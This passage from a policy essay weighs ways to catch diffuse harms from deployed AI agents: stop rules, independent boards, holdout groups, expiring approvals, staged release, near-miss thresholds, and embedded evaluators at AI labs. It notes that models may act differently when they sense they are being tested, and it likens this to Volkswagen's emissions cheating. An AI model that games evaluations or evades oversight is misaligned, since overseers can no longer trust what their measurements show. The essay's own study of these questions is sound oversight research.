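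Reporting deadlines matter little for diffuse harms. Providers in the EU have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident, all counted from when they become aware of it. The agent that causes 100 losses a day would cause at most 1,500 in those 15 days, but hundreds of thousands if the harm went unnoticed for years.

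Lawmakers had good reason to keep the definitions narrow, because a duty to report every wrong answer would give regulators more reports than they could handle. A duty to measure and publish the rate of certain harms each year would work better for diffuse harms than a longer list of reportable incidents.

California also has laws that do not depend on these definitions. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Public nuisance law covers harm to the public at large, so it might apply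 to a diffuse harm without a provable victim. In this case, though, the state sued over a discrete attack, four months after it happened.

### Stop rules and independent boards

A stop rule is a measured threshold, set in advance, at which use must stop. In drug trials, an independent board usually monitors results that the company and the doctors cannot see, so that people who hope the drug works do not decide when the evidence against it is strong enough to stop the trial.

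Such a board advised Merck to end its Vioxx trial early. In 1989 another board found that encainide and flecainide, two heart-rhythm drugs already in wide use, were killing patients they were supposed to protect. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Doctors had little reason to suspect the drugs before the trial, because people with damaged hearts often die suddenly.

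The provider of the money agent could give a similar board its CUSUM chart and agree to restore the previous version if the chart triggers an alarm. The board would not have to establish the cause first, just as a stock exchange can halt trading before anyone knows why prices moved.

More than half of a test's alarms could be false. Suppose 5% of updates are harmful, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag 40 harmful ones and about 48 harmless ones. A second, independent and equally accurate test of those updates would flag 32 harmful ones and about two harmless ones. A provider could therefore stop giving an update to new users at the first alarm and withdraw it at the second, though existing users would remain exposed between the two.

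A company can also meet a threshold without reducing the harm. The money agent's provider could lower the rate of missed payments by turning away customers already in debt. Volkswagen went further, fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models might produce a similar result without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being tested or overseen affects their behaviour. Measuring outcomes among real customers avoids some of this problem, because there is no separate test to recognise.

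### Holdout groups

A stop rule needs something to compare the results with, such as a holdout group of people who don't get the agent. When almost everybody else uses the agent, chance variation in such a large group hardly matters, so the holdout needs only half as many people as each group in a trial with two equal groups. For the money agent that is about 83,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of its users.

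Withholding a good agent from a holdout group does a small amount of harm. If the money agent reduced missed payments from 1.0% to 0.9%, the holdout group would miss about 83 more payments in a year than if it had used the agent. If the agent raised the rate to 1.1% and nobody noticed, its users would miss 100,000 more payments than without it.

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang reported in 2015 that people who were shown more or worse adverts gradually learned to ignore them, an effect they found in long experiments but not in short tests. Google then halved the number of adverts in mobile search results. It had a financial motive, because people who ignore adverts earn it less money later. But the provider of the money agent loses little when a customer misses a payment to a bank, so it might never set up the comparison unless required to.

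People in a holdout group can also switch to a competitor's agent. If half of them did, and that agent did the same harm, the measured difference would halve and the group would need four times as many people, about 332,000. Holdout groups of individuals are of little use for measuring damage to a whole labour market, because people without the agent lose jobs too. Researchers would have to compare regions or industries, and few governments would keep a region without AI for long enough.

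### Approvals that expire

Normally a product stays on the market unless someone acts against it. This works poorly for diffuse harms, because few people complain about them. If approval expires after a set period, the provider has to produce evidence to renew it, and without that evidence the product comes off the market.

The European Union approves pesticides for up to ten years at first and then requires a new review. The case of the weedkiller glyphosate shows that an approval can continue past its expiry date. It was due to end in December 2022, but the safety review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023 the member states could not agree to renew or reject it, and the Commission renewed it for ten years. That may have been the right decision, but farmers' dependence on the product and a shortage of time both favoured keeping it.

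Because AI models change often, a yearly approval would have to cover a provider's service rather than one version of a model. The provider might have to show measured rates of harm for every version it had used that year. Heavy paperwork would favour large companies, which could spread the cost over more customers.

The United States has no approval system of this kind for AI. Perez notes that the executive order of June 2026 says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something closer to such a system that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified outsiders to test models before release and a government agency like the FAA to have the power to block or pull dangerous ones. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI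 research. A model that gives millions of people slightly worse financial advice could pass all four.

### Staged release

Under a staged release, a provider gives a system to a few users first and expands access if the results are good. If the agent that causes one serious loss per million user-days is first released to only 1% of its users, it causes one loss a day instead of 100.

Staging prevents little of the harm that occurs while the data needed for detection accumulates. If detection takes data from 500 million user-days, about 500 losses occur in those user-days, whether the data takes five days to collect at full scale or 500 days at 1%. Staging prevents much more harm during delays that do not depend on the amount of data. If losses take three months to come to light, the agent causes about 9,000 of them in that time at full scale and 90 at 1%.

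OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before each step from isolated research to use by employees and then by outside customers. The earlier stages matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

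A limited release can still miss a harm if the developer measures the wrong thing. In its limited trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured whether users were pleased, and they were. Some harms appear only at full scale. If a hundred accounting firms try out an agent, the number of trainees hired across the country will not noticeably change, however long the trial lasts.

### Near-miss thresholds

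Near misses usually outnumber accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. If the agent almost caused 100 serious losses for each one it caused, its provider would have 10,000 near misses a day to count. A rule could require the provider to restrict the agent when the rate passed a fixed limit. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 because of repeated near misses, though it used its judgement rather than a published limit.

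Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically watch for near misses, but no such system is widely used for AI. For subtle errors, a near miss could be a mistake that a reviewer catches before it reaches a client. For loss of oversight, a company could plant faults for reviewers to find, and slow further automation if they catch fewer than, say, 80% of them. A near-miss threshold may be most useful for loss of oversight, because other measures of oversight are so poor.

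But penalties can discourage honest reporting. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A rule that restricted a company after its fiftieth report would give its staff a reason to stop reporting before they reached that number. Thresholds therefore work better with automatic logs or an outsider's count than with voluntary reports.

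### Whether companies keep their advance commitments

A threshold set in advance is useful only if the company still follows it when doing so becomes expensive. Most of the relevant thresholds for AI are in companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate, and that companies may revise the policies.

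Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for this exception is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception applies in close races, when a company is under the most pressure to take risks.

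OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published in August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The threshold was a measured trigger fixed in advance, and it affected the pace of the work, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

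OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives the company credit but notes that Altman described the decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. If so, commercial interest and safety both favored withholding the model, and the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when they conflict.

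On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) on their most capable models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

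With a safety case, as with an expiring approval, work stops by default unless someone can justify continuing. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. It was still writing the framework when it published the proposal, three days before it resumed the training it had paused in September. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but it still writes the cases and decides whether they are good enough.

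Only a law could prevent a company from changing its mind. Perez argues that companies' promises to slow development leave open how to stop a system already in use. He proposes a legal duty to keep agents stoppable wherever a stop is possible, and emergency powers to order a halt through the cloud providers and other infrastructure that agents run on. He also wants independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence.

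### Embedded evaluators

For now, evaluators' access depends on what companies agree to. On 12 September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI have since made different arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. For now, Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights.

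The first major result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusions and how much was redacted, but they cannot check the reasoning.

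OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives narrower access to four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

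Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

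Evaluators' independence is a concern at Anthropic too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

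These evaluators could find the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and Transluce will look at how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. They are less likely to find diffuse harm among customers. Reuters reports that even METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic. This protects users' privacy, but it also keeps evaluators from seeing much of the evidence that an agent is giving users slightly worse advice. A holdout group and an independent board could provide that evidence without outsiders reading anyone's conversations, because the board would need only each group's totals.
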